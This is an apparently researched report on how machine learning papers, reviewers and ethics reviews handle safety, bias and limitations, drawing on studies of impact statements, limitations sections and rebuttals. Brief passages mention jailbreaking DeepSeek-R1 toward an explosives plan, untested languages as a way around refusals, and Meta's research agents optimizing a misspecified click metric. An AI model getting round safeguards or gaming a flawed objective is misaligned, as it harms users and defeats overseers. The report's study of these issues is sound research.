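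Liu and colleagues print the frequency of this argument as "14%, N = 23", but in a sample of 231, 23 statements would be 10% and 14% would be about 32 statements. This report uses the count. The percentage may be a copying error, since they also give 14% for malicious users, but the count could be wrong instead. The argument is fairly common either way.

The argument that bias comes from the data is often correct. Someone who publishes a general method doesn't choose which records a bank will feed into it ten years later. If the bank's past lending decisions were discriminatory, a system that copies them will discriminate too, and the bank is the one that can inspect the records.

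Methods can also add to the bias in their data. Zhang and Sabuncu, in a 2020 statement about training with priors (assumptions built into a model before it sees any data), acknowledged that some priors could introduce unwanted bias. Theoretical work by Chen and colleagues describes when an algorithm amplifies the bias it receives. Authors who blame the data are therefore claiming that their own method adds no bias. They could test this by training on a dataset with a known skew and measuring whether the outputs are more skewed than the data.

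Without such a test, a bank or other data supplier that reads "the data should be unbiased" doesn't learn how much bias the method can tolerate, or which kind matters most. The supplier needs to know this because nearly all data about people is biased to some degree.

### The whole subfield shares the problem

Braverman and colleagues made this argument when they wrote that clustering in general has problems with fairness and privacy. Liu and colleagues call the argument common but don't count how often it appears. They think it serves both to defend the paper, because the authors add no new harm, and to present the problem as one the authors can't solve, because no single paper can fix a whole subfield.

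In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure the hidden tendency toward simple solutions that a network picks up from the way engineers train it. In their checklist, they conceded that the method could speed up the development of neural networks and so "shares the many risks of advancing AI", but added that none of those risks were "in any way specific to our work".

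There are good reasons to leave these questions to others. If every paper on neural networks repeated the same paragraph about the dangers of AI, readers would learn to skip it, and the few paragraphs that said something new would be harder to find. Some problems also need a response that one team can't produce alone, such as a shared test or a rule about datasets. Liu and colleagues recognise that authors may fear repeating what others have said, or taking undue blame for a problem that isn't mainly theirs.

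If every team in a subfield argues that its work creates no new harm, no one takes responsibility for the problem. A method can also increase harm without creating a new kind. A clustering method that runs ten times faster, for example, allows people to commit existing kinds of privacy violation on much larger collections of data. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2020 that any reinforcement learning method (one that learns by trial and error) might find military use, and that theirs was "no exception". The statement is accurate, but a reader can't tell from it whether their method suits military work better or worse than others.

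Other researchers in the subfield learn nothing new from such a sentence. They would learn more if the authors cited a work that examines the shared risk and said whether their own method increases or reduces it. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend that authors say which harms are specific to the paper and which belong to the subfield, and that they start with the specific ones.

Rudoler and colleagues' answer also shows how loosely the checklist categories fit this argument. They ticked "n/a", which the conference defines as meaning that the work has no societal impact. "No" would have been closer, because their explanation described positive impacts, acknowledged shared risks and stated that the paper doesn't discuss negative impacts.

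### Practitioners know their domain better

Some authors leave the problem to practitioners, by which they usually mean people with expertise in the area of application, such as doctors or engineers. They reason that nobody can predict the harms without knowing the domain, so the people who know it should both find the harms and deal with them. One team wrote at NeurIPS 2021 that practitioners "need to pay sufficient attention to various perspectives on their problems" and to the method's assumptions.

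People who apply a method in their own field can judge its harms better than the researchers who designed it. A nurse knows which mistakes on a ward are dangerous and which are merely annoying, while someone who designed a general statistical method probably doesn't. A researcher who guessed at the harms in twenty professions would get many of them wrong.

Practitioners' knowledge of the setting doesn't justify leaving the problem to them, because they also need to know how the method behaves. Kumar and colleagues admitted in 2020 that practitioners can struggle to foresee what an algorithm will do once it is in use. A nurse knows what harm an error would do, but the authors are more likely to know when the method will make one. Practitioners can handle the problem only if the authors pass on that knowledge, and Liu and colleagues found that authors tend to give little guidance.

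A few papers do a better job of handing the problem to others. Mate and colleagues, whose algorithm makes recommendations to community health workers, warned in 2020 that a worker's data-entry mistake could produce a wrong recommendation, so a clinic that reads the paper knows to check data entry.

Practitioners may also pass the problem along. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), researchers questioned industry developers about responsibility. The developers said they were committed to preventing harm but ultimately left the main responsibility to their users. They mostly thought about responsibility in terms of money, customers and the law. One exception, a developer working on healthcare AI, felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. The study is old and covers only a few viewpoints, but it shows how a researcher could pass a warning to a company, and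 the company to a patient, without anyone running a test.

Experts on AI risk don't think users should carry the main burden. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 of them rated how responsible different parties are for dealing with each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). They rated users as moderately responsible at most and gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI. Governments, regulators and standards bodies were close behind, with medians of 4 to 5 for most kinds of risk. The experts' definition of responsibility included being able to address the problem as well as having a duty to.

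These ratings cover companies and institutions, and they don't apply as well to three doctoral students with a new clustering algorithm. They apply more directly to companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a company can't see or stop everything people do with its model after release, so deployers have to do some of the safety work themselves. But the company knows how it trained the model, and it can test the model before release and decide to withhold it. If it tells deployers to add their own safeguards, it matters a great deal whether it also gives them filters and test results. Nobody appears to have counted how often reports on open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 supply these and how often they give only the instruction.

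### Future work will address it

Liu and colleagues illustrate this argument with the meta-learning paper by Bronskill and colleagues, which calls for further study of uncertainty, but they do not count how often the argument appears. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), about systems that learn to build their own software tools, has a similar answer in its checklist. The researchers did not expect "any immediate societal impact or harms", but they discussed possible future risks and the "precautions that should be taken in future research" on systems that improve themselves.

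Research does proceed in steps, and the better an open problem is described, the more useful it is to later researchers. One team at NeurIPS 2021, concerned that trained agents might not act in line with human values, suggested using data on human preferences to adjust and filter the agents before deployment. That gives other researchers a method to try. Bronskill and colleagues named only a topic, and many authors offer less than that.

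Papers that call for "future work" almost never specify who should do it. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) counted how often this happens in a different field, research on generative AI in higher education, by identifying clauses that express an obligation and recording who was supposed to meet it. The obligation fell on institutions or their policies in 37 clauses, researchers or authors in 18, students in 6, and nobody in particular in 33.

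Nobody seems to have done the same for machine learning papers. The closest figure comes from the 2020 impact statements, where authors who recommended a way to reduce harm did not say who should carry it out in roughly a quarter of cases. A clause-by-clause count could show how often papers make each of the three arguments that Liu and colleagues did not count.

Future work can address a harm before it happens only if the method isn't yet in use. That is a fair assumption for most theory, but not for a company's live product. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes AI agents at Meta that propose changes to search-ranking models, write the code, train the new versions and decide which to keep. Engineers set the objective and review the final model. In one campaign the agents tried 1,097 changes and kept 325, and the resulting model increased the number of searches by 0.23% in a large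 test on real users.

Asked whether they had discussed both positive and negative impacts, Li and colleagues answered "no". They explained that the paper "does not yet give a comparably concrete discussion of risks", and listed five:

- reward misspecification, which means giving the agents an objective that rewards the wrong thing
- adaptive overfitting, where repeated attempts produce a model that suits the test data too closely
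- unsafe changes to the model
- increased use of computing power
- different effects on different users

This answer is more candid than many "yes" answers, and the list is specific enough for someone to work through. But the team already had evidence on several of these risks. An earlier version of the agents had optimized a click metric that gave too much credit for easy predictions and didn't track results with real users, which is reward misspecification. The later campaign took about 360,000 hours of processor time. The user test might have shown whether some groups fared worse than others, if the team had compared them. The new model also made pages load more slowly, and the team notes that an agent optimizing only for quality would not reveal this on its own.

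In their broader impact section, Li and colleagues call on researchers to check agents' results as rigorously as human ones, log every experiment, and hold a human accountable for what the agents produce. These steps would make the research more trustworthy, and careful logs could help someone trace an unsafe change. But the steps would not show whether the new ranking serves some users worse than others, and Li and colleagues don't say who should find out.

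## What do limitations sections admit, and what do they leave out?

Li and colleagues listed adaptive overfitting among the risks of their agents at Meta. If it happened, the improvement they measured might not be real. This would affect the paper's evidence as well as the product's users, and authors usually discuss problems with their evidence in a limitations section.

*REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) defines limitations as drawbacks in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. It separates these from broader impacts, which belong in an impact statement.

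An author can describe a gap fully and honestly as a limitation without mentioning who might get hurt. In an example from Smith and colleagues' worksheet, a team pays crowd workers to label social media comments as toxic or not. The team could report as a limitation that the findings reflect these workers' idea of toxicity and may not hold for other groups. The same bias also has a possible impact, since a platform using the labels might delete harmless posts by people whose way of speaking the workers misjudged. For interpretability, Smith and colleagues list an accurate model that is hard to interpret as a trade-off between two qualities, which is a fair technical description but doesn't mention anyone who might be harmed.

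### What stops researchers from stating limitations

Smith and colleagues developed REAL ML, a set of exercises that helps researchers find and write up the limitations of their own work. They first interviewed 20 machine learning researchers, who each searched one of their own papers for limitations as if it were still unpublished. Six experts from neighbouring areas, such as psychology and research ethics, then criticised the exercises. Four more researchers later tried a near-final version on papers they were still writing.

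Over half of the participants mentioned the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One tried to disclose only a few, even when aware of others, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another usually stopped at three or four. Advisers had told two junior researchers that they listed too many.

The clearest evidence of deliberate omission comes from one participant, who knew of limitations that could harm society but left them out "because societal impacts aren't mentioned in other ML research papers". Another, who had tested a model only on Western music, could have written two more pages on the dataset's narrow cultural range and its effects on society, but thought doing so would waste a machine learning audience's time.

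These interviews can show that such reasons exist, but not how common they are. Most participants volunteered through social media and were probably more interested in limitations than the average researcher, which makes their reluctance more striking.

One participant objected to any speculation about untested risks, comparing it to the unfounded health warnings that have worried pregnant women for decades. This is a reasonable concern about vague warnings, and REAL ML addresses it by telling authors to report what they know first and clearly label any speculation.

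The exercises have four steps:

1. Authors list possible sources of limitations, such as a lack of money, a failed experiment or a choice of dataset (15 minutes).
2. They write down every limitation they can find, using a list of seven common types (30 minutes).
3. For each limitation, they consider what they could have done instead and what reviewers, other researchers, practitioners and affected people need to know (10 minutes each).
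4. They draft the section (25 minutes).

The third step can turn a vague warning into useful advice. The worksheet's example is a method for reducing unfairness that works only if its users collect demographic data. The authors could have chosen a method with weaker fairness guarantees and better privacy. Practitioners need to know that they can't use this method where the law forbids collecting such data, and that they need informed consent elsewhere.

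The fourth step is less helpful for safety. Authors who run short of space are advised to focus on whatever most affects the validity of their findings, and to discuss serious harms separately as broader impacts. A model can have valid results and still be dangerous, so its dangers would be among the first things cut from the limitations section.

All four researchers who tried the near-final version felt better prepared to write about limitations. But they were colleagues or close collaborators of the team that made it, and nobody compared their papers with papers written without it.

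### What 16,000 limitations sections contain

The language technology conferences EMNLP and ACL made limitations sections compulsory in 2022 and 2023, respectively. Before that, fewer than 10% of papers had one. By EMNLP 2025, all of them did.

Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, collected 16,067 limitations sections from ACL and EMNLP papers published between 2020 and 2025. They had a language model split each section into short passages and label each one by topic. The researchers decided whether to add any new topics the model proposed.

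| Limitation | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope of the study, of any kind | 10,091 | 62.9% |
| Computing power or memory | 3,285 | 20.5% |
| Languages covered (part of scope) | 2,145 | 13.4% |
| Too little data | 2,019 | 12.6% |
| Skewed or unrepresentative data | 1,615 | 10.1% |
| Biased or unfair systems | 453 | 2.8% |
| Lack of interpretability | 278 | 1.7% |
| Misuse | 246 | 1.5% |
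| Other harm to society | 228 | 1.4% |
| Privacy and security | 192 | 1.2% |
| Toxic output | 128 | 0.8% |

(The row for languages adds up the researchers' yearly counts.)

At most 1,247 papers, or 7.8%, mention bias, misuse, privacy, toxicity or other social harms. That total counts a paper once for each harm it mentions, and some papers surely mention several, so the true share lies between 2.8% and 7.8%. Even 7.8% is well under half the share of papers that mention computing power.

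Authors described bias as skew in their data more than three times as often as they described it as a risk to people. The comparison is rough because the count for skewed data includes cases unrelated to social bias, such as a dataset with too few examples of one grammatical category. Still, it is consistent with the idea that a limitations section encourages authors to treat bias as a technical matter.

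Researchers who study a problem were often the most likely to mention it. Papers on human-centred language technology raised social and ethical risks at 5.8 times the expected rate, and papers on interpretability mentioned a lack of interpretability at 3.3 times the expected rate. The rates for capability papers are therefore probably lower than the averages in the table. Surprisingly, limits on computing resources came up about as often in papers written entirely at large companies (19.3%) as in papers with no large company involved (19.7%).

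On a sample of 150 papers, the language model agreed with the human annotators on the labels about as well as they agreed with one another. But only three of those papers involved misuse and two involved interpretability, and the researchers ran the test before the labels for bias, privacy, toxicity and social harm existed. The difference between 1.5% and 1.7% is too small to be meaningful. Labeling errors could explain the gap between computing power and misuse only if the model had missed more than nine in ten mentions of misuse.

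A bigger reason for caution is that authors can discuss harm in a separate ethics section. ACL Rolling Review rejects papers without a limitations section before they reach reviewers, but an ethics section is optional. Some authors surely discuss bias or misuse only there, and Thaeprasit and colleagues did not examine ethics sections.

Other researchers have studied ethics sections separately. Benotti and Blackburn (2022) classified 90 statements from ACL 2021 by hand, recording whether authors mentioned who might benefit, who might be harmed and whether the harm would fall mostly on marginalised groups. According to Jinnath and Zhao, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) extracted 1,580 ethics statements and compared the concerns in them with those of the general public. Checking both the limitations and ethics sections of the same papers would show how many authors mention harm in neither.

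### Admitting a problem and then postponing it

Three quarters of the limitations sections contained a passage about future work. Only 15% described a step the authors had already taken to reduce a limitation, including steps that failed. Most of the future-work passages had nothing to do with safety, so the 75% is not a rate of deferral in the sense used here.

Thaeprasit and colleagues also studied how authors order their points. They shuffled the passages of each section 2,000 times to see how often each sequence would arise by chance. When authors followed a limitation with something other than another limitation, they turned to future work 40% of the time, compared with 33% in the shuffled versions. Authors also tended to put good results just before a weakness. The researchers call the first pattern a "soft landing" and the second a "preemptive buffer", though they can't tell whether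 authors do either on purpose.

Toxic output is an exception. Authors who mentioned it turned next to future work in only 7% of cases, compared with 26% expected by chance, and to a step they had taken in 19%, compared with 9%. They also reported such steps unusually often after mentioning privacy. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 57 cases for toxicity and 80 for privacy. Authors may report steps on these two problems more often because a small team can filter offensive text or remove names from a dataset within an ordinary project, whereas preventing misuse after release is much harder.

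Some authors postpone a problem without admitting it. In 90 papers from 2025, the limitations section stated no limitation, and in the cases the researchers checked by hand, any limitation appeared only as a proposal for future work. An author might call extending the method to more languages an interesting direction without saying that the study covered only one. *LimGen* (2024) likewise found, in a manual reading of 60 papers, that many presented future plans as limitations.

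### Labelling real sentences

Thaeprasit and colleagues give a real example of each kind of passage. The six below all bear, or could bear, on safety, bias or interpretability. They come from different papers, some of which may not be capability papers, so they illustrate the labels but can't show how common each label is.

| What the authors wrote | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "our models have not been examined on languages beyond English" | Omission | They admit a gap in testing but don't mention what a failure in another language could do |
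| They used a standard pronunciation model "for convenience", and it may disadvantage people who pronounce words differently | Admission only | They name a group at risk, but neither act nor ask anyone else to |
| The "black box nature" of the models makes them hard to understand and has ethical implications | Admission only | They name the problem and leave it there |
| The generated text may be fictional, so nobody should use it to train models that learn facts | Deferral | They tell users exactly what to avoid |
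| Their models "should be utilized with caution", with careful use of methods for reducing bias and toxicity | Deferral | They leave the work to users and don't name a method |
| They generated hundreds of thousands of test cases to reduce the effect of a language model's bias | Action | They did the work themselves |

This section adds the label "admission only". Omission, denial, deferral and action cover most of what authors do in impact statements, but in a limitations section an author can also state a problem without suggesting that anyone work on it. This may be more honest than a vague call for future research, but it leaves no one responsible for the problem.

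None of the six sentences denies a danger. That isn't surprising, since the section is meant to list weaknesses, and an author who sees no danger can write about something else. The first sentence, about untested languages, shows how easily a danger can go unmentioned. Untested languages are a routine technical limitation for a translation system, but if the model is supposed to refuse dangerous requests, they could be a way around its safeguards. A reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether the authors thought of that.

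Readers could also use a complete limitations section to find what its authors left out, but they would need to know what to look for, and software may help with that. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) describes a system in which several language models propose limitations for a paper and another combines their lists, marking which limitations the authors stated and which the system inferred. Comparing the two groups across thousands of papers could give a rough count of omissions, if people checked a sample for limitations the models had made up.

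### Do reviewers punish candour?

Conferences know that authors are afraid to admit limitations. The NeurIPS checklist, as reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), acknowledges that authors may expect reviewers to use their honesty as grounds for rejection. It warns that the outcome could be worse if reviewers discover a limitation the paper doesn't acknowledge, and promises that reviewers will be told not to penalise honesty. In 2023, ACL told its reviewers to "not penalize the authors for seriously thinking through the limitations of their work", and specifically included ethical limitations.

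The NeurIPS warning is sensible, but it isn't enough to make admitting a flaw the safer choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that admitting a flaw lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points, and that having reviewers discover it lowers the chance by 20. An author who cares only about acceptance will still hide the flaw if reviewers have less than a one in four chance of finding it. Their chance may often be low, since *LimGen* found that in over half of the 60 papers it examined, the stated limitation was hard to work out from the rest of the text.

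The instruction is also difficult to follow. If a team writes in its limitations section that it tested its medical model on patients from a single hospital, a reviewer may think the evidence is too weak to publish. Reviewers are supposed to make such judgements about the research, but rejecting the paper for that reason has the same effect on the authors as penalizing them for honesty.

No one seems to have directly tested whether reviewers punish admitted limitations. The nearest evidence is in *Reproducibility in NLP*, where Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 checklists that authors had submitted with their papers. The more often authors answered "yes", the more likely their papers were to be accepted. Reviewers may have held each "no" against the authors, but careful teams probably write better papers and can also answer "yes" more often. The questions were also about reproducibility,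 not harm. A proper test would randomly assign reviewers to read the same paper with or without a frank paragraph on its weaknesses, then compare their scores.

### The comparison with medicine

In medicine too, Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012) suggested in *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* that many authors balance "utter honesty" against the risk of not getting published. Their paper is a commentary and not a count. *All that glitters isn't gold* covers 300 biomedical articles published in 30 journals in 2007, and 81 of them (27%) didn't mention any limitations.

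Language technology papers now include a limitations section more often, because the field's conferences reject papers without one. Explaining how a limitation affects a paper's conclusions is a harder standard to meet. John Ioannidis's *Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature* (2007) examined 400 articles published in 2005 in highly cited journals. According to a summary by the Embassy of Good Science, a research integrity website, 17% of the articles contained the word "limitation", "caveat" or "caution", and none mentioned a limitation that affected its conclusions.

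Thaeprasit and colleagues did not check how often language researchers meet this standard, but their word counts suggest that meeting it would be difficult. The median limitations section at EMNLP 2025 was 139 words long, and the average one covered three kinds of limitation. That leaves about 46 words for each kind, including any excuses and plans for future work.

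## What happens when a reviewer raises safety or bias?

A reviewer can still ask about a possible harm that a paper's limitations section leaves out. Most of what researchers know about how authors reply comes from ICLR, which publishes the reviews and rebuttals of rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

### How often reviewers raise it

Nobody appears to have published the share of reviews that mention safety or bias. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, came close. They collected more than 74,000 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, sampled 4,000 papers, and had a language model label each weakness the papers' reviewers mentioned. One of their ten named categories, "Broader Impact, Ethics & Relevance", covered complaints that authors had ignored bias, fairness or safety, had not discussed risks to society, or had exaggerated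 the benefits of their work.

They don't report a rate for this category. Their chart of common weaknesses includes only categories that averaged more than one mention per review, so it would omit a complaint that half of all reviewers made once. When they describe the chart, they mention unclear writing, weak baselines, narrow datasets and poorly explained algorithms, but not ethics.

Kargaran and colleagues also used the labels to predict each reviewer's score before the rebuttal. Complaints about novelty were the strongest predictor, followed by complaints about experiments. The ethics category was not among the eleven strongest predictors, either as a weakness or a strength. This doesn't prove that reviewers disregard safety when they score a paper. The researchers rescaled their data before fitting the model, which usually gives a rare complaint a small coefficient even if the complaint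 lowers the score a lot when it occurs.

They counted weak interpretability separately, as a problem with a paper's results. Anyone could work out the rates for safety, bias and interpretability cheaply, since the reviews and code are public and the whole analysis cost $500 in computing credits.

Ethics reviews show roughly how often reviewers consider a concern serious enough to refer to someone else. Liu and colleagues report that 50 papers at NeurIPS 2021 had public ethics reviews. These include every accepted paper that had an ethics review, so at most 2.1% of the 2,334 accepted papers had one. Reviewers surely asked about harm more often than that, because they could do so in an ordinary review without flagging the paper. Some of the flags, though, were about plagiarism rather than harm.

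### The replies open to authors

*DISAPERE* (Kennard, O'Gorman and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of 506 pairs of reviews and rebuttals from ICLR 2019 and 2020. Graduate students in computer science labelled every sentence, and the labels on the roughly 11,100 rebuttal sentences show what authors were doing in each one. The table shows the labels most relevant here. The examples are invented and assume that a reviewer has asked the developers of a face recogniser about its error rates on different skin tones.

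| What the authors do | Share of rebuttal sentences | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report that they have done the task | 8.58% | "We have added error rates for six skin tones to the appendix." |
| Promise to do it for the final version | 2.01% | "We will report error rates by skin tone in the camera-ready version." |
| Accept the suggestion for future work | 1.30% | "This is an excellent idea, which we hope to explore in future work." |
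| Reject the request | 1.16% | "A fairness audit is outside the scope of a paper on network design." |
| Concede a criticism | 2.70% | "The reviewer is right that most faces in our test set are light-skinned." |
| Play down a criticism | 2.43% | "Our test set is unbalanced, but so are the ones that earlier papers used." |
| Reject a criticism | 10.37% | "Our test set is balanced, as the appendix shows." |

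The labels in the first four rows apply to requests for a change and cover 13% of all rebuttal sentences. In about two thirds of those sentences, authors reported a finished task. They promised one for the final version in 15%, left it to future work in 10% and refused in 9%. These are shares of sentences rather than requests, and authors may write more about an experiment they have run than about one they won't run.

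Authors who accept a reviewer's suggestion as future work are deferring it. This reply is easy to write because they can agree with the reviewer and do nothing. Refusing the suggestion is more candid but more likely to start an argument.

Safety requests make up an unknown part of these figures. The students could assign a reviewer's comment to one of seven aspects of a paper, such as clarity, originality or replicability, none of which was ethics or safety. Authors may well postpone bias tests more often than other tasks. They may have only a few days for new experiments, which gives them good reason to run a missing baseline first, since its absence casts doubt on the paper's main claim and a missing bias test usually doesn't. The reviews also predate the first NeurIPS to require impact statements.

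The labels are somewhat noisy too. When two students labelled the same rebuttal, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.48.

### What a vague or evasive reply costs

Kargaran and colleagues also had the language model label the replies in their sample. They then fitted a regression to predict whether a reviewer would raise, keep or lower the score after the rebuttal. A positive number in the table means the outcome was more likely when authors replied in that way, with the other measured factors held constant.

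| Type of reply | Score rises | Score stays the same | Score falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarification backed by evidence | +0.23 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Generic or vague defence | −0.29 | +0.26 | +0.03 |
| Playing down the importance of the point | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| Not addressing the concern directly | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Vague promise of improvement | +0.09 | −0.15 | +0.05 |

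Reviewers mostly left their scores unchanged after vague replies. Since 75% of scores in 2025 stayed the same anyway and only 1% fell, a team whose paper is already likely to be accepted risks little by answering a question about bias with generalities. A team with a borderline paper has more at stake. In 2025, 56% of papers whose average score rose were accepted, compared with 8% of those whose average didn't change, although the papers that rose had also started with higher scores.

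Every vague promise also counts as a vague defence in this scheme, so the coefficient of +0.09 for vague promises suggests that reviewers responded better to them than to other vague replies, not that reviewers rewarded them. The estimates are also unstable. The coefficient for vague promises varied by almost its own size over ten runs of the analysis.

In the labelling scheme, the code closest to a deferral covers authors who approve of a suggestion but leave it to future work. That code is not among the fifteen strongest predictors that Kargaran and colleagues list, so their results don't show whether a plain deferral helps or hurts. They also didn't analyse replies about safety separately.

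Much depends on the reviewer's initial review, whatever authors write in response. The reviewer's initial score was the strongest predictor of a score change, followed by the average score from the other reviewers. Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, studied the same two conferences and reached a similar conclusion. Reviewers whose comments read as more favourable than their score later raised it 32% of the time, compared with 8% for those whose comments read as harsher than their score.

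Louis and colleagues could predict score increases from the initial reviews with an accuracy of 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the exchange with the authors raised the accuracy to 0.80. The features of the exchange that best predicted the outcome were mostly ways a rebuttal can fail.

Both studies are observational. Authors who can answer a question about bias with evidence may have done more careful work, and reviewers may have raised their scores for that reason.

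### Ethics reviews at NeurIPS 2021

Ethics reviews are better evidence on this question because harm is their main subject. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. In 67 reviews (70%), the reviewer raised a matter of judgement, such as discrimination, surveillance or the use of a questionable dataset. In 21 reviews (22%), the reviewer raised a matter of policy, for example that the authors hadn't documented approval for research on people or animals.

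Ethics reviewers asked for discussion more often than for practical steps. They recommended identifying or discussing a problem in 49 reviews (51%) and doing something towards mitigation in 26 (27%), and some of the mitigation requests were for a fuller discussion of it. One reviewer told authors that they did not have to "fix" two ethical concerns but should explain how these affected the value of their model. Another, reviewing a paper on an attack that exposes private data, thought the authors should ideally publish a defence with it but would accept a discussion of possible protections. Authors could have met many of these requests with a well-written discussion that left the problem for others to solve.

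A few reviewers asked for more than added text. Wenzheng Chen and colleagues had developed a method for working out the lighting and materials in a picture. Their ethics reviewer wanted to know how well it performed on different people's faces, not only on the whole dataset, which amounts to asking for a bias test. Another reviewer advised a team to drop its experiments on predicting whether people are attractive. Reviewers recommended removing something in only 6 reviews, compared with 64 in which they recommended adding something.

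In 14 reviews (15%), reviewers excused the authors by describing the problem as one that belonged to the wider field. One reviewer recognised that two datasets Carlos Riquelme and colleagues had used to train an image model were ethically questionable, but wrote that the question of using them "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". Other reviewers rejected this kind of excuse. One objected when a team answered criticism of how much data its method needed by saying, in effect, that every other method has the same problem.

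Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, counting a joint reply to two reviewers as two replies. Each time, they said they would adopt at least some of the suggestions. Many also defended their work:

| Defence | Replies (of 56) | What the authors did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits | 15 (27%) | Pointed to good uses, such as helping people who cannot speak |
| Narrower use | 12 (21%) | Limited the situations in which anyone should apply the work |
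| Correction | 11 (20%) | Corrected something the reviewer had written |
| Precedent | 6 (11%) | Cited earlier papers that had made the same choice |

One team hoped that researchers would use its model but did "not want the model to be used for production purposes". In another reply, the authors explained that they had used a dataset called 80 Million Tiny Images only because an earlier paper had. They agreed to replace it with another dataset, a concrete change that was probably not difficult.

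The record of 56 acceptances out of 56 is less impressive than it sounds, because agreeing required little of authors. Organisers checked the changes before acceptance only when they had made acceptance conditional on them, which was rare. Some of the promises also deferred the problem. Sitan Chen, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka had studied how someone can reconstruct a neural network by sending it queries. They told their reviewers that the dangers were "very real", and promised to discuss them in the final version and to formulate new directions for preventing such attacks, which left the prevention itself to unspecified later work.

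The record also covers only 50 of the 265 papers that had ethics reviews. NeurIPS rejected the other 215, and their reviews are not public. If authors argued with an ethics reviewer and lost, the exchange is probably not public either. NeurIPS rejects most submissions anyway, so the high number of rejections doesn't show that an ethics flag causes a paper to be rejected.

### Promises that don't reach the final paper

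Chen and Gurevych (2026), in *Commitment Checklist*, examined whether authors keep the promises they make in rebuttals. They used one language model to extract every commitment from the rebuttals of 7,192 papers at ICLR 2025, and another to check whether each promised change appeared in the final paper. The rebuttals contained 84,739 commitments, almost 12 per paper, and the second model classified about 24% of them as unfulfilled. For 1,050 papers at EMNLP 2024, the figure was 27%.

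Chen and Gurevych sorted the unfulfilled commitments by type. At ICLR, missing experiments or comparisons were the most common, at 28%. A missing discussion or statement of limitations came second, at 16.5%, or roughly 3,400 cases. They class these cases as serious but easy to fix. They suspect that authors promise such passages to satisfy reviewers, then leave them out to save space or to avoid drawing attention to a weakness, but the study didn't measure authors' motives.

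The 16.5% is a share of the broken promises, so it doesn't show how often authors break a promise to add a discussion. The 3,400 omissions would be about one in nine if authors had promised 30,000 discussions, but almost half if they had promised only 7,000. Chen and Gurevych don't report how many promises of each type authors made. Their category also covers every kind of discussion, most of which probably had nothing to do with harm, and it leaves out promised bias tests, which would count as experiments.

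The overall figure of 24% is also uncertain. Three language models were 74% to 78% accurate on a sample of 600 commitments. If every author had kept every promise, a model with 75% accuracy would still label 25% of the promises as broken, slightly more than Chen and Gurevych found. If the model's only mistake had been to overlook broken promises, the true figure would be about 49%. The errors probably ran in both directions, so neither extreme is likely, but we can't tell from the audit where the true figure lies between them.

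Even the accuracy figures are uncertain. Human evaluators accepted the reference answers only 73% of the time, which suggests that people find it hard to agree on whether a promise has been kept. Chen and Gurevych also didn't test the model they name for checking promises, which is newer than the three they did test.

Some of the papers may not belong in the audit. Chen and Gurevych describe their ICLR sample as all papers, and it seems to include rejected ones. By Kargaran and colleagues' figures, ICLR 2025 had 11,672 submissions and accepted just under 32% of them, or about 3,700 papers, which is just over half of the 7,192 in the sample. Researchers whose paper was rejected don't prepare a camera-ready version for the conference and may have made the promised changes elsewhere. Still, rejected papers can't explain the whole result, since the EMNLP sample contained only accepted papers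 and had a slightly higher share of unfulfilled promises.

The success rate also depends on what counted as a promise. The model's instructions counted statements such as "We have added", which describe changes authors say they have already made. These promises are easy to keep, so they raise the success rate. The instructions also gave "We push this to future work" as an example of a promise. If a reviewer asked for a safety test and the authors replied this way, the model could mark the promise as fulfilled once the final paper mentioned future work, even though nobody had run the test.

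Chen and Gurevych stress that broken promises aren't always a sign of bad faith. Authors have little time between acceptance and the final deadline, and an experiment can fail or be uninformative. The researchers propose an automated checklist to remind authors of their promises and let them explain any gaps.

### DeepSeek-R1

Reviewers at a scientific journal can give authors months to respond, which is enough time for new safety tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek went through this process with R1, a language model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and described it that month in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The journal *Nature* published a revised version on 17 September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). R1 was probably the first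 major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

The preprint's abstract, typical of a capability paper, presents a new way of training a model to reason. The weaknesses it mentions are that an early version wrote unreadable text and mixed languages. Scientific American reports that after the referees commented, the team described the model in less human terms and added details about its training data and its safety. This account links the safety details to the review, but it doesn't establish whether a referee demanded any particular test or whether the team would have published that test anyway.

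One of the referees was Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He welcomed the precedent and argued that it becomes very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks unless companies share much of this process publicly.

In the *Nature* version, Guo and colleagues include a statement on ethics and safety. They acknowledge that a user could jailbreak R1 (trick it into ignoring its safeguards) and obtain something like a plan for making explosives. They add that R1's reasoning ability, the capability they are reporting, would make such a plan more workable. Few of the impact statements described earlier are as direct.

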